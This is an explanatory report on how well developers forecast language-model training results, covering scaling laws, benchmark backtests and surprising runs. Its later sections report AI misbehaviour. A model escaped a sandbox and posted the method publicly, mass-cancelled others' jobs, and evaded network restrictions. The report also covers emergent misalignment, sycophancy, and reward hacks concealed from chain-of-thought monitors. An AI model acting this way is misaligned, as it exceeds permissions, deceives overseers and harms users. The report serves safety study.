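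A developer that changes its data therefore can't assume that the old constants still hold, and may need a new series of small runs. Comparing the old and new models is also difficult. Patel and Han scored theirs on benchmarks because they didn't think loss on a fixed text was a fair way to compare models trained on different data. The same objection applies to OpenAI's record. Raschka says developers adjust things such as the share of code in the training text, and a larger share would presumably lower the loss on OpenAI's code more than on other writing.

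Some new methods, like the placement of normalization layers, help more as models grow. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that saves about a tenth of the computation at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer who tested it only at the smaller scale would underestimate the improvement at the larger one. The developer would need small runs across a wide enough range of sizes to detect the growing benefit.

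### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December 2026, with an article by Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though the speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That supports gw's view that OpenAI's earlier delays make its break look sharper. But OpenAI's delays can't explain a speed-up at Anthropic, which must have another cause if it is real.

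The levels of the two curves are not comparable, because the companies used different test texts and different tokenizers. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. For example, two models that predict a passage equally well might each have a total loss of 900. If one tokenizer cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, as long as both companies used the same passage.

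### Gains that the loss does not measure

Techkoll reports that two measures of task performance, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's own capability index, show no break at the time when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. The ECI uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) that estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together. This puts all the models on one scale even if they never took the same tests.

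Three METR researchers have offered a hypothesis to explain this, in a note that had less review than METR's usual reports. Models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example when they reason at length before answering. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes, and both indices let models use output tokens flexibly. OpenAI's progress could then have come mainly from better reasoning in some years and better pretraining in others, while overall performance rose more steadily.

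The timing of an earlier break in the trend fits their idea. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures, including the ECI, around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. These models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times faster than other models. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time. The three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well, so the speed-up may have been smaller elsewhere.

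OpenAI's reasoning model o3 is further ahead of GPT-4o than o1 was, with about the same pretraining loss. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The scores appear to be on the ECI scale, where the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and GPT-5 (150) is slightly smaller. Dividing 149 by 127 gives a factor error of 1.17, which means little, however small it looks, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

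Even Kaplan, who values loss as a way to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, writes that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on the ECI with almost no change in loss. He concludes that loss doesn't measure much of what makes models capable.

Even when the loss is the right thing to forecast, a developer can't tell from it which abilities to prepare for. In the post that proposes limits on AI based partly on loss, Pachocki wrote that he expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he also wrote, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". A model with a loss of 0.76 would be five or six months from that range at the rate loss has fallen since February 2026, or about three years at the earlier rate.

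## Predicting task performance from smaller models

Researchers forecast how many exam questions a new model will answer correctly, or how many software bugs it will fix, by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models, much as they do for the loss. Some of these forecasts have been within a percentage point of the actual score, while others have missed by more than ten points.

### How a smooth loss becomes an uneven score

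Schaeffer and colleagues traced how a model's probabilities become a multiple-choice score. The testing software looks up the probability the model gives each listed answer, out of everything the model could have written. It then divides these probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 100%. The answer with the highest probability counts as the model's choice, and the question scores 1 if that answer is right and 0 if wrong.

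Suppose three models of increasing size face the same question with four possible answers.

| Model | Probability of right answer | Probabilities of wrong answers | Loss on right answer | Share of right answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 3.91 | 40% | 1 |
| Medium | 0.04 | 0.05, 0.005, 0.005 | 3.22 | 40% | 0 |
| Large | 0.08 | 0.06, 0.03, 0.03 | 2.53 | 40% | 1 |

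Each model gives the right answer twice the probability that the previous one did, so the loss falls by 0.69 each time. But the score goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1, because the medium model gives one of the wrong answers a higher probability than the right one. A forecaster who tracked only the probability of the right answer could not predict these changes in the score.

The researchers measured the effect on five families of models and twelve benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the right answer's probability by the total probability of the listed answers, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Converting these shares into right-or-wrong scores weakened the relationship further.

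Averaging over a benchmark doesn't cancel these fluctuations. When probability moves from one wrong answer to another, the score changes only if one of them was close to beating the right answer, so the gains and losses don't necessarily balance. A better forecast would need a separate curve for every wrong answer to every question. This might be possible, because the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together as models grow. But for any one probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

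### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to "emergent abilities", which seem to be absent in small models and appear in larger ones. On such tasks, models below a certain size score about as well as guessing would, so their scores can't be used to predict how well a large model will do.

Schaeffer and two coauthors argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tasks. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 70% per token it gets 17% of answers right, and at 90% it gets 59%. Steady improvement on each token therefore looks like a sudden leap in the score. Small test sets exaggerate the effect, since a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will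 usually score zero on a hundred questions.

The dispute has since narrowed. Changing the metric removes some jumps, but Lourie and colleagues cite later work in which others remained "stubbornly emergent". Another group found that scores become predictable only after the pretraining loss falls below a threshold. Schaeffer's later work on multiple-choice questions also limits the 2023 argument. It found that using the Brier score, a smoother measure that gives partial credit for probability on the right answer, did not restore the lost predictability.

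Even a jump that comes entirely from how the task is scored can surprise a developer if the score measures what matters in practice. A five-step program for breaking into a computer is useless if any step fails. A developer could get some warning by measuring success at each step, but only if it knows what the steps are and its small models can sometimes complete them.

### How many tasks scale smoothly

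Sudden jumps are only one of the ways in which task scores can depart from a smooth curve. Of the 46 tasks that Lourie and colleagues re-examined, 18 (39%) improved smoothly, and the other 28 fell into five patterns:

- inverse scaling, where scores get worse as the loss improves;
- nonmonotonic scaling, where scores change direction along the way;
- noisy scaling, where there is a trend but the results scatter widely around it;
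- trendless scaling, where scores have no clear relation to the loss;
- breakthrough scaling, where scores follow an S-shaped curve that is hard to extrapolate from its flat beginning.

Changing the text used to measure loss reversed the ranking of two pretraining collections, C4 and RedPajama, on CoQA. It can also create a gap where there was none. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, models pretrained on the two collections followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When loss was measured on computer code, the C4 models appeared much better than RedPajama models with the same loss. The models and their HellaSwag scores were the same in both comparisons.

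Differences between testing set-ups matter too. Besides CommonsenseQA, MMLU and BoolQ also gave different trends in two projects. MMLU scores rose in both, but with very different amounts of noise. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend in one project because that project's models covered too narrow a range of losses. The two projects used different prompts, numbers of worked examples and sometimes numbers of answer choices. One project's software had wrong answers marked as correct for a test called SIQA, so the researchers left it out.

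Lourie and colleagues got the 39% figure by classifying the shapes of curves. They did not measure how far off a forecast would have been, so the figure is not a success rate for forecasts. A forecast for a noisy task might still be within a few points, and a smooth curve can bend beyond the largest model tested. All 46 tasks came from one project, and the models in the comparison project had only 20 million to 1 billion parameters. Some tasks may have looked trendless because the models were too small to do them. Lourie and colleagues also accept that better methods could make such forecasts reliable, just as training neural networks was difficult at first and later became routine.

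### Backtests on larger models

More favourable results come from studies that did measure forecast errors. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They skipped the loss and fitted each benchmark score directly to the computation used in training:

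−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of questions answered correctly, adjusted so that random guessing counts as zero, and C is the amount of computation, measured in operations. A and α are constants for each benchmark. If Q is 30% at 10²⁰ operations and 45% at 10²¹, then −ln Q falls from 1.20 to 0.80, a factor of 0.66. Another tenfold increase in C should multiply it by 0.66 again, to 0.53, which corresponds to a Q of 59%.

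They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used it to predict runs up to 6.7 times larger. Across twelve benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points, or 4.7% of the score. The relative error was 0.6% on SciQ, a set of science questions, but 9.7% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and 13.4% on LBPP, a programming test.

Many earlier forecasts first predicted the loss on a task and then converted that loss into a score. Krajewski and colleagues compared two versions of this two-step method with their own formula and found average relative errors of 6.4% and 6.7%, against 2.0% for their formula. They think the second step magnifies errors from the first. A close fit to small runs also doesn't guarantee a good forecast. On ARC-Challenge, one of the two-step versions fitted the small runs better than a rival one-step formula but predicted the large ones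 worse.

These results hold only for a fixed training recipe. When the team trained models on C4 alone, the scores on code and mathematics were no better than chance, so a curve fitted to the original mixture would have been useless for predicting those scores. The formula is also reliable only above an amount of computation that varies by task, and it doesn't cover post-training.

Developers often attempt much longer extrapolations than 6.7-fold. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) extrapolated much further with the two-step method in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and forecast the scores of two models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Together, the small models used about 1% as much computation as the two large ones. By the usual approximation, the large models used about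 80 and 200 times as much computation as the largest small run.

The table gives their forecasts for the 13-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | Forecast (%) | Result (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.3 | 51.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 82.1 | 83.0 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 59.9 | 61.6 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 85.3 | 83.2 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6 | 74.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.9 | 48.6 | 3.7 |
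| ARC-Easy | 77.2 | 87.2 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.7 | 63.8 | 11.1 |

None of these is a bad miss by the factor-of-2 test, but when scores are high, the share of wrong answers is more revealing. On ARC-Easy, the forecast implied that the model would get 22.8% of questions wrong, but it got 12.8% wrong, a factor error of 0.56. Both large misses underestimated the score, because the first step predicted too high a loss and the second predicted too low a score for a given loss.

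Bhagia and colleagues also tried one-step forecasts but, contrary to the Apple result, preferred two steps for MMLU and HellaSwag. The two studies used different extrapolation distances and training recipes, so it isn't clear that either method is better in general. A developer would do best to test both on its own past models. To avoid one form of emergence, Bhagia and colleagues scored each answer by the probability the model assigned to its full text, because models can't reliably pick a lettered option until they have several billion parameters.

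Multiple-choice tests are also easier to forecast than tasks that require writing out a solution, which is usually what people want from a model. None of the 46 tasks in the smooth-curve count required a written solution. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested forecasts of how often models solve mathematics problems within a given number of attempts. They predicted the results of a 12-billion-parameter model by fitting formulas to models and checkpoints trained with less compute, and repeatedly refitted them, each time raising the compute limit closer to the target model's.

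For up to 100 attempts per problem, forecasts based on computing power became reliable once the fit included a model that used at least about a hundredth of the target model's computation. The error then levelled off at about 10%. But this is an error in the logarithm of the success rate, so its practical size depends on how often the model succeeds. If the true rate is 50%, the forecast is off by a factor of 1.07. At 2% it is off by a factor of about 1.5, and at 0.1% by about 2. The method can therefore work well for common successes but miss badly for an ability that has only just begun to appear.

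The same researchers also tried forecasting from the probability that models assigned to correct written solutions. The constants in this formula stabilized even when they were fitted to models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target. This did not make the forecasts clearly more accurate, and the researchers tested only one family of models.

All these studies have an advantage over a real forecast, because researchers can know the large model's scores when they choose their tasks and formulas. Bhagia and colleagues left out two benchmarks on which their small models did not improve steadily. Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored less than five points above chance. Both choices are sensible, but a developer can't leave a dangerous ability out of its forecast just because small models are bad at it.

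### Forecasts that start after training begins

A developer can get a more accurate forecast by waiting until the large run has started. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict the rest of a run from its first 20%. The network's inputs are the task scores so far and the probability the model gives to each of 256,000 words of text, rather than only the average. Two models with the same average loss can be good at predicting different words, and these differences help predict their task scores.

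On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped formula. The formula had an unfair advantage because the researchers gave it the true future loss. Its error was about four times larger on unfamiliar families of models than on repeats of the runs used to fit it.

Unlike most studies of this kind, Hu and colleagues also checked how often the results fell within their forecast ranges. The 80% ranges contained 77.6% of the results, which is far better than most human experts do. However, most of the runs were similar to those the network had learned from. The forecasts were also available only after a fifth of the training was over, too late to help a developer decide whether to start a run, though they could help with deciding whether to stop it or prepare safeguards.

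*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) used early checkpoints to predict later scores by measuring how much probability models gave to solutions written by experts. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still give high probability to the crucial steps of its solution. Curves based on this measure predicted scores after 18 times as much computation with roughly half the error of other methods.

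### What post-training can add

The forecasts described so far are for pretrained models, but people mostly use post-trained ones. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected about 7,000 evaluations of openly available models. For each amount of pretraining computation, they estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models would not exceed. This score approximates the best that current methods can get out of a pretrained model, which is useful for a safety team to know. For models pretrained with 10²⁴ operations, it was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on the hardest problems from MATH.

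They then fitted this ceiling to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the ceiling was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. A shortfall of two points would still mean that twice as many models exceeded the ceiling as intended, 4% instead of 2%. The average error across all six benchmarks was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a ceiling that ignored computation.

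The ceiling for mathematics kept rising as developers found better ways to train models of the same size, so an estimate from older models would have been too low. Zhang and colleagues tested each ceiling only within the range of computation that the older models had covered, so their result can't show whether the ceilings would hold for a much larger model.

### Coding agents

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line and a file editor. Its score depends on both the model and the software around it. In early 2025, for *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues tested a Claude model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The model solved about 33% of them with a simple set-up, compared with 62% for the best public set-up using the same model.

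They therefore made two forecasts for January 2026: 54% with a simple set-up and 87% with the best one (elsewhere they give 55% and 85%). They extended the trend in models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, and converted the expected rating into a benchmark score. In backtests on 38 models and six other benchmarks, the typical error was about 9.5 percentage points, although some of the test periods were only two months long.

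The forecast for simple set-ups was much too low. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, solved 76.8% of problems in a test that ran every model with the same basic agent. That is 23 points above the forecast. The factor error for successes is only 1.4, but the model failed on about half as many problems as expected (23% instead of 46%). The comparison is approximate because Pimpale and colleagues used a different agent.

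The forecast for the best set-ups was slightly too high. According to OpenAI, the record in February 2026 was 80.9%, about six points below the forecast. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* gives a similar 79% for a model released that month. The gap between simple and elaborate set-ups was about four points, rather than the expected 33. A likely reason is that developers had begun training models to reason and use tools, so the models depended less on the software around them.

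Before the results were in, Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) warned that some of the forecasters thought their estimates were too conservative, because the method didn't account for recent gains from letting models reason for longer. The estimates turned out to be too conservative for simple set-ups but not for the best ones.

Part of the shortfall at the top may have come from the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that developers stop relying on it. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. A model that solved every problem properly could therefore score only 84%, below the forecast of 87%. OpenAI also found that models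 had seen some of the problems and solutions during training, which can raise their scores without improving their coding ability.

Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% range from October 2025 to September 2027. The software company Morph (2026) lists 95% for Claude Fable 5 by September 2026, so agents appear to have reached 90% within that range. But given the benchmark's faulty tests, a score that high may partly reflect familiarity with the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels it "Flawed". A developer that forecasts a score also needs to check that the test can still measure ability at that level.

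### Rare failures

Safety teams also need to predict how often a finished model will do something harmful once people use it. The model may do so once in 100,000 conversations, while the developer can test only a few thousand. The teams therefore have to extrapolate from a small number of uses to a large number of uses of the same model.

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) studied a method that gives every test a risk score, such as one based on the probability that the model will reveal a secret password. The forecaster takes the ten or so highest scores and plots them against their rarity on a logarithmic scale. Extending a straight line through these points gives the expected worst score in a much larger number of uses. For example, if one test in 100 scores above 2 and one in 1,000 scores above 3, the line predicts that one in 100,000 will score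 above 5.

This method typically predicts a worse failure than the one that happens. The bias depends on how many top scores the forecaster uses and how much larger the deployment is than the test, but it is in this direction for almost any practical choice of the two.

The dangerous exception is a rare type of input on which the model fails badly. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is of this type. A test with 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none of them, in which case the straight line will describe only the milder failures and nothing in the test results will reveal the problem. Among 100,000 real uses, about ten will involve such prompts, so the forecast will be too low.

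Schwarzer and Niekum tried to fix this by training models so that their failures became easier to forecast. The first version often did this by making the models fail more, so the researchers blocked any change that would increase the risk. The revised version substantially reduced forecast errors in a password-guarding game and a simple navigation task. In both, the researchers knew what the rare dangerous inputs were and could include them in training, which a developer facing an unknown failure can't do.

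### Error and extrapolation distance

A forecast's accuracy depends on more than the distance between the small models and the target. Bhagia and colleagues used the same small models to forecast all eight benchmarks, but their errors for the larger target ranged from 0.3 to 11 points. The errors below are in percentage points unless the table states otherwise, and they are not all directly comparable because the tasks differ.

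| Method | Extrapolation distance | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Score directly from computation (Krajewski and colleagues) | Up to 6.7 times the computation | 1.5–2.0 on average |
| Two steps, through the task loss (Krajewski and colleagues) | Same larger runs | 4.4–4.7 on average |
| Two steps, through the task loss (Bhagia and colleagues) | About 80 and 200 times the largest small run | 3.8 and 4.2 on average; 11.1 at worst |
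| Success rate on mathematics problems (Schaeffer and colleagues) | Up to about 100 times the computation | About 10% of the logarithm of the success rate |
| Neural network that sees the start of the run (Hu and colleagues) | From the first 20% of a run to the rest | 2.0 on average, against 3.6 for an S-shaped formula |
| Reading expert solutions (Patel and colleagues) | 18 times the computation | About half that of other methods |
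| Ceiling after post-training (Zhang and colleagues) | Next period's models, same range of computation | Coverage within 2 on four of six benchmarks |
| Coding agent, simple set-up (Pimpale and colleagues) | About 11 months | 23 too low |
| Coding agent, best set-up (Pimpale and colleagues) | About 11 months | 6 too high |
| Worst failure from a small test (Schwarzer and Niekum) | From a small test to a much larger number of uses | Usually too high; too low if the test misses a rare type of failure |

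## Training runs that surprised their developers

In studies of task scores, researchers choose what to forecast and then measure the error. Developers also report surprises that nobody set out to measure, such as an unexpected ability or unwanted behavior in a finished model. A surprise counts as a misprediction only if there is a record of what the developer expected. That record can be a number, a written statement, or a safety decision that made sense only if the developer expected the model to behave well. Very few AI cases include a numerical forecast.

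### Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners, largely because the model was so good at breaking into computer systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety and capability report published with the model, describes a "striking leap" over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6.

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control. Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. When Anthropic asked it to write working exploits for flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic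 repeated the experiment. According to the paper, Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this, and the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

The size of the leap depends on what one counts. The ratios below compare the two models, not a forecast with a result.

| Measure | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws reproduced (CyberGym benchmark) | 67% | 83% | 1.2 |
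| Less severe crashes caused in open-source programs | About 260 | 595 | 2.3 |
| Different Firefox flaws exploited | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 | 181 | About 90 |
| Open-source programs fully taken over | 0 | 10 | – |

Almost all the successful Firefox attacks used the same two flaws, so the 181 exploits are largely one achievement repeated. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage an attack can do. Even so, a rise from almost never succeeding to succeeding routinely matters a great deal to a safety team, and forecasts based on smaller models are least accurate for this kind of change.

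Outside evaluations support the claim of a large improvement. Epoch AI compared scores on about fifteen security benchmarks and called the model a major advance in writing exploits. Britain's AI Security Institute found that it improved on earlier models, though performance in the field was already rising rapidly. Other external testers reported that it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert more than 10 hours. It failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system.

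It is less clear that anyone's forecast was wrong. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it recalled writing the previous autumn that AI's progress in cybersecurity "could become quite fast". In March 2026 the company added that models were unlikely to remain much worse at exploiting flaws than at finding them. The second statement is weak evidence of foresight, because Anthropic staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February. But the first predates that model's release by months and was right about the direction. Neither statement included a number, so we can't calculate a factor error.

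The closest Anthropic came to a forecast was comparing Mythos Preview with an extrapolated trend. It used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and fitted a line with one bend to its best models' scores over time. The slope after the bend was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the slope before it, depending on which of three earlier models marked the bend. Extending the earlier trend would therefore have underestimated the gain since the bend by a factor of roughly two to four. The measurement is rough because few benchmarks are hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely, and Anthropic says a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could change its score.

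Anthropic attributes the gain to particular, undisclosed advances by its human researchers. If that is right, the trend was a poor forecast partly because it could not account for advances that nobody had made yet. Anthropic's researchers could have updated their expectations after testing the new methods on small models, but the company has not said what they expected.

Early signs during training suggested that the model had very strong general abilities, so Anthropic added a 24-hour safety review before staff could use it widely.

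### Rare reckless actions

The safety review led to a clearer misprediction. Reviewers found no evidence that the model had harmful goals of its own and recommended letting staff use it. Over the following weeks, Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user asked the model to escape from a secured computer and notify a researcher. It did so, then posted details of the method on several public websites without being asked. In another incident, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job, and it shut down everyone's similar jobs despite specific warnings to be careful.

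Anthropic wrote that it had not been aware of the level of risk when it first deployed these versions internally, and that "this kind of surprise sets a concerning precedent". The company had made no numerical estimate, but it had approved the model for internal use based partly on a test that missed the problem.

On tests of how models choose to act, every version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used appeared safer on average than Opus 4.6. But staff gave the more capable model harder tasks, wider access and less supervision, so its rare mistakes could do more damage. A forecaster could therefore have correctly predicted how often the model would misbehave and still have been wrong about the resulting harm.

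Rare actions are also easy to miss in a short review. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses during internal use. Its automated audit, which it also ran during training, currently covers about 2,300 simulated sessions per model. If a dangerous action happened once in 10,000 sessions, an audit of that size would have a 79% chance of missing it. The audit may do better than this because it deliberately creates tempting situations, but Anthropic also had difficulty using it to simulate the long sessions on networked computers in which most of the trouble occurred.

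There had been a hint of this in training. In about 0.05% of episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions and download data that would let it skip part of the task, and in about 0.01% it succeeded. Researchers saw behaviour of this kind at the time and were concerned, but couldn't tell whether it would carry over to real work. In its separate risk report on the model, Anthropic says it later added training tasks that penalized such behaviour. The final version was much better, though the company doesn't think the problem has disappeared.

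### Runs that seemed to disappoint

Evidence of disappointing runs comes mostly from the press, and developers' own statements tend to be more favourable. In December 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that at least two large training runs for OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, had fallen short of researchers' hopes. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that the model was not a reasoning model and wouldn't "crush benchmarks".

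OpenAI staff later said in a talk that they had aimed to make GPT-4.5 ten times smarter than GPT-4, measured by effective computation, and had succeeded. In the company's published loss record, GPT-4.5 is about level with the much later GPT-5.5, so its pretraining seems to have worked well. Anyone who expected the low loss to bring equally impressive results on difficult tasks would still have been disappointed, especially since smaller reasoning models were already doing better on some of them. Without OpenAI's forecasts from before the run, outsiders can't tell whether the result fell short of them.

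In April 2025, Meta said that Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training, beat several leading competitors on science and mathematics benchmarks. The following month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed the model's release because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. The delay suggests that Meta had expected more, but it may also have raised its standards as competitors improved. The report doesn't give a predicted score to compare with the result.

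Journalists can also confuse a poor training run with a benchmark that poorly predicts everyday use. *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) covered such a complaint the day after Google announced Gemini 4 with impressive scores. Google disputed the criticism, but even if the critics were right, Google may have forecast the benchmark scores correctly.

None of these cases can be counted as a bad miss, but leaving them out biases the record. A company has a reason to announce a model that does unexpectedly well, but it can delay, rename or further train one that does badly. Upward surprises are therefore probably overrepresented among the published cases.

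### Small changes with broad effects

Some of the best-documented surprises come from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a relatively small set of examples. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan et al., 2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant gave the user code with a security flaw and didn't mention it. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost none.

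Two comparisons helped narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become hostile, and neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. So the insecure code was not enough to produce the effect, which seemed to depend on the assistant's apparent intention to deceive the user.

Before publishing, the team also gave other researchers a list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents rated the real results as highly surprising. This is better evidence than most case reports offer, because people who already know a result often feel they would have guessed it. However, the team didn't ask for a predicted rate, so there is no forecast to compare with the 20%. The fine-tuning was also a deliberate experiment, and the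 team might not have published it if the model had simply learned to write insecure code.

OpenAI had a comparable surprise with a product that millions of people were using. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. Its post-mortem makes it fairly clear that the company had thought the update was ready, because standard evaluations had looked good and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version.

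Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers. None of its release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The company thought the problem came from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. For the same reason, a trial that measures whether users like the answers would tend to miss sycophancy.

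Developers can also be wrong about which stage of training produces a behaviour. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind took a Gemini model that had only been through pretraining and trained it on Gemini's collection of example answers. Contrary to the team's expectations, most of the safety-related properties it studied seemed to come from these two steps rather than later ones such as reinforcement learning. The team warns that the finding may not apply to other models or later versions of Gemini. A developer with the same mistaken expectation could watch reinforcement learning closely for changes in safety and pay too little attention to the example answers.

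### Runs that differed from the plan

A forecast assumes that the developer will carry out the run as planned. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a run in which Google did not do so. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers read these steps to check for bad behaviour. Google penalised the model for taking shortcuts, but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well as its answers.

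These shortcuts, called reward hacks, get a high score in training without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures from the run, which was small and did not contribute to any released model. As quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the use of words related to hacking fell by 61% during training, but features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

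If the solution features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, these figures imply that there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would then have risen about fourfold, from 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned would have fallen by only about a tenth, from 89 to 80. The model's use of hacking vocabulary fell much further, perhaps because it wrote about each hack more briefly or in milder terms.

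Someone who judged the run by its mentions of hacking would have concluded that hacking had fallen to 39% of its original level, when it had risen to 126%. That estimate is too low by a factor of 3.2 and gets the direction of the change wrong. Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty could not depend on the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. It was a small run, though, and the size of the effect might be different in a large one.

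Anthropic reported a similar mistake in the training of Mythos Preview. Because of a technical error, the code that assigned rewards could see the model's written reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small part of the science and engineering training. Anthropic doesn't know how much this changed the model's reasoning, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to reason without showing it or to keep a secret.

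The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so comparing Mythos Preview with these earlier models can't isolate the error's effect. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that the error went unnoticed for a long time. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning.) A separate, earlier error of this kind had also affected Opus 4.6, but in far fewer episodes. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after discovering the earlier error.

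Training differed from what developers intended for at least three released models and one experimental run. A capability forecast may still be accurate after such an error, because the reward code still scored the model's work. The error is much more likely to undermine a forecast of how far developers can trust the model's written reasoning, and a safety plan may depend on both forecasts.

### What a usable record would contain

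Case reports can't show how often training runs surprise their developers, because developers have little reason to write about a run that went as expected. If a tenth of runs were surprising, and developers described half of those but only one in twenty of the others, more than half of the published runs would be surprising. Outsiders can't correct for this, because they don't know how many large runs a company has started or abandoned.

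The public record also usually lacks what developers expected before a run. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss is the best-known exception. Anthropic's comparison of Mythos Preview with an earlier trend is useful, but the trend was fitted afterwards, so it doesn't show what the company's researchers predicted.

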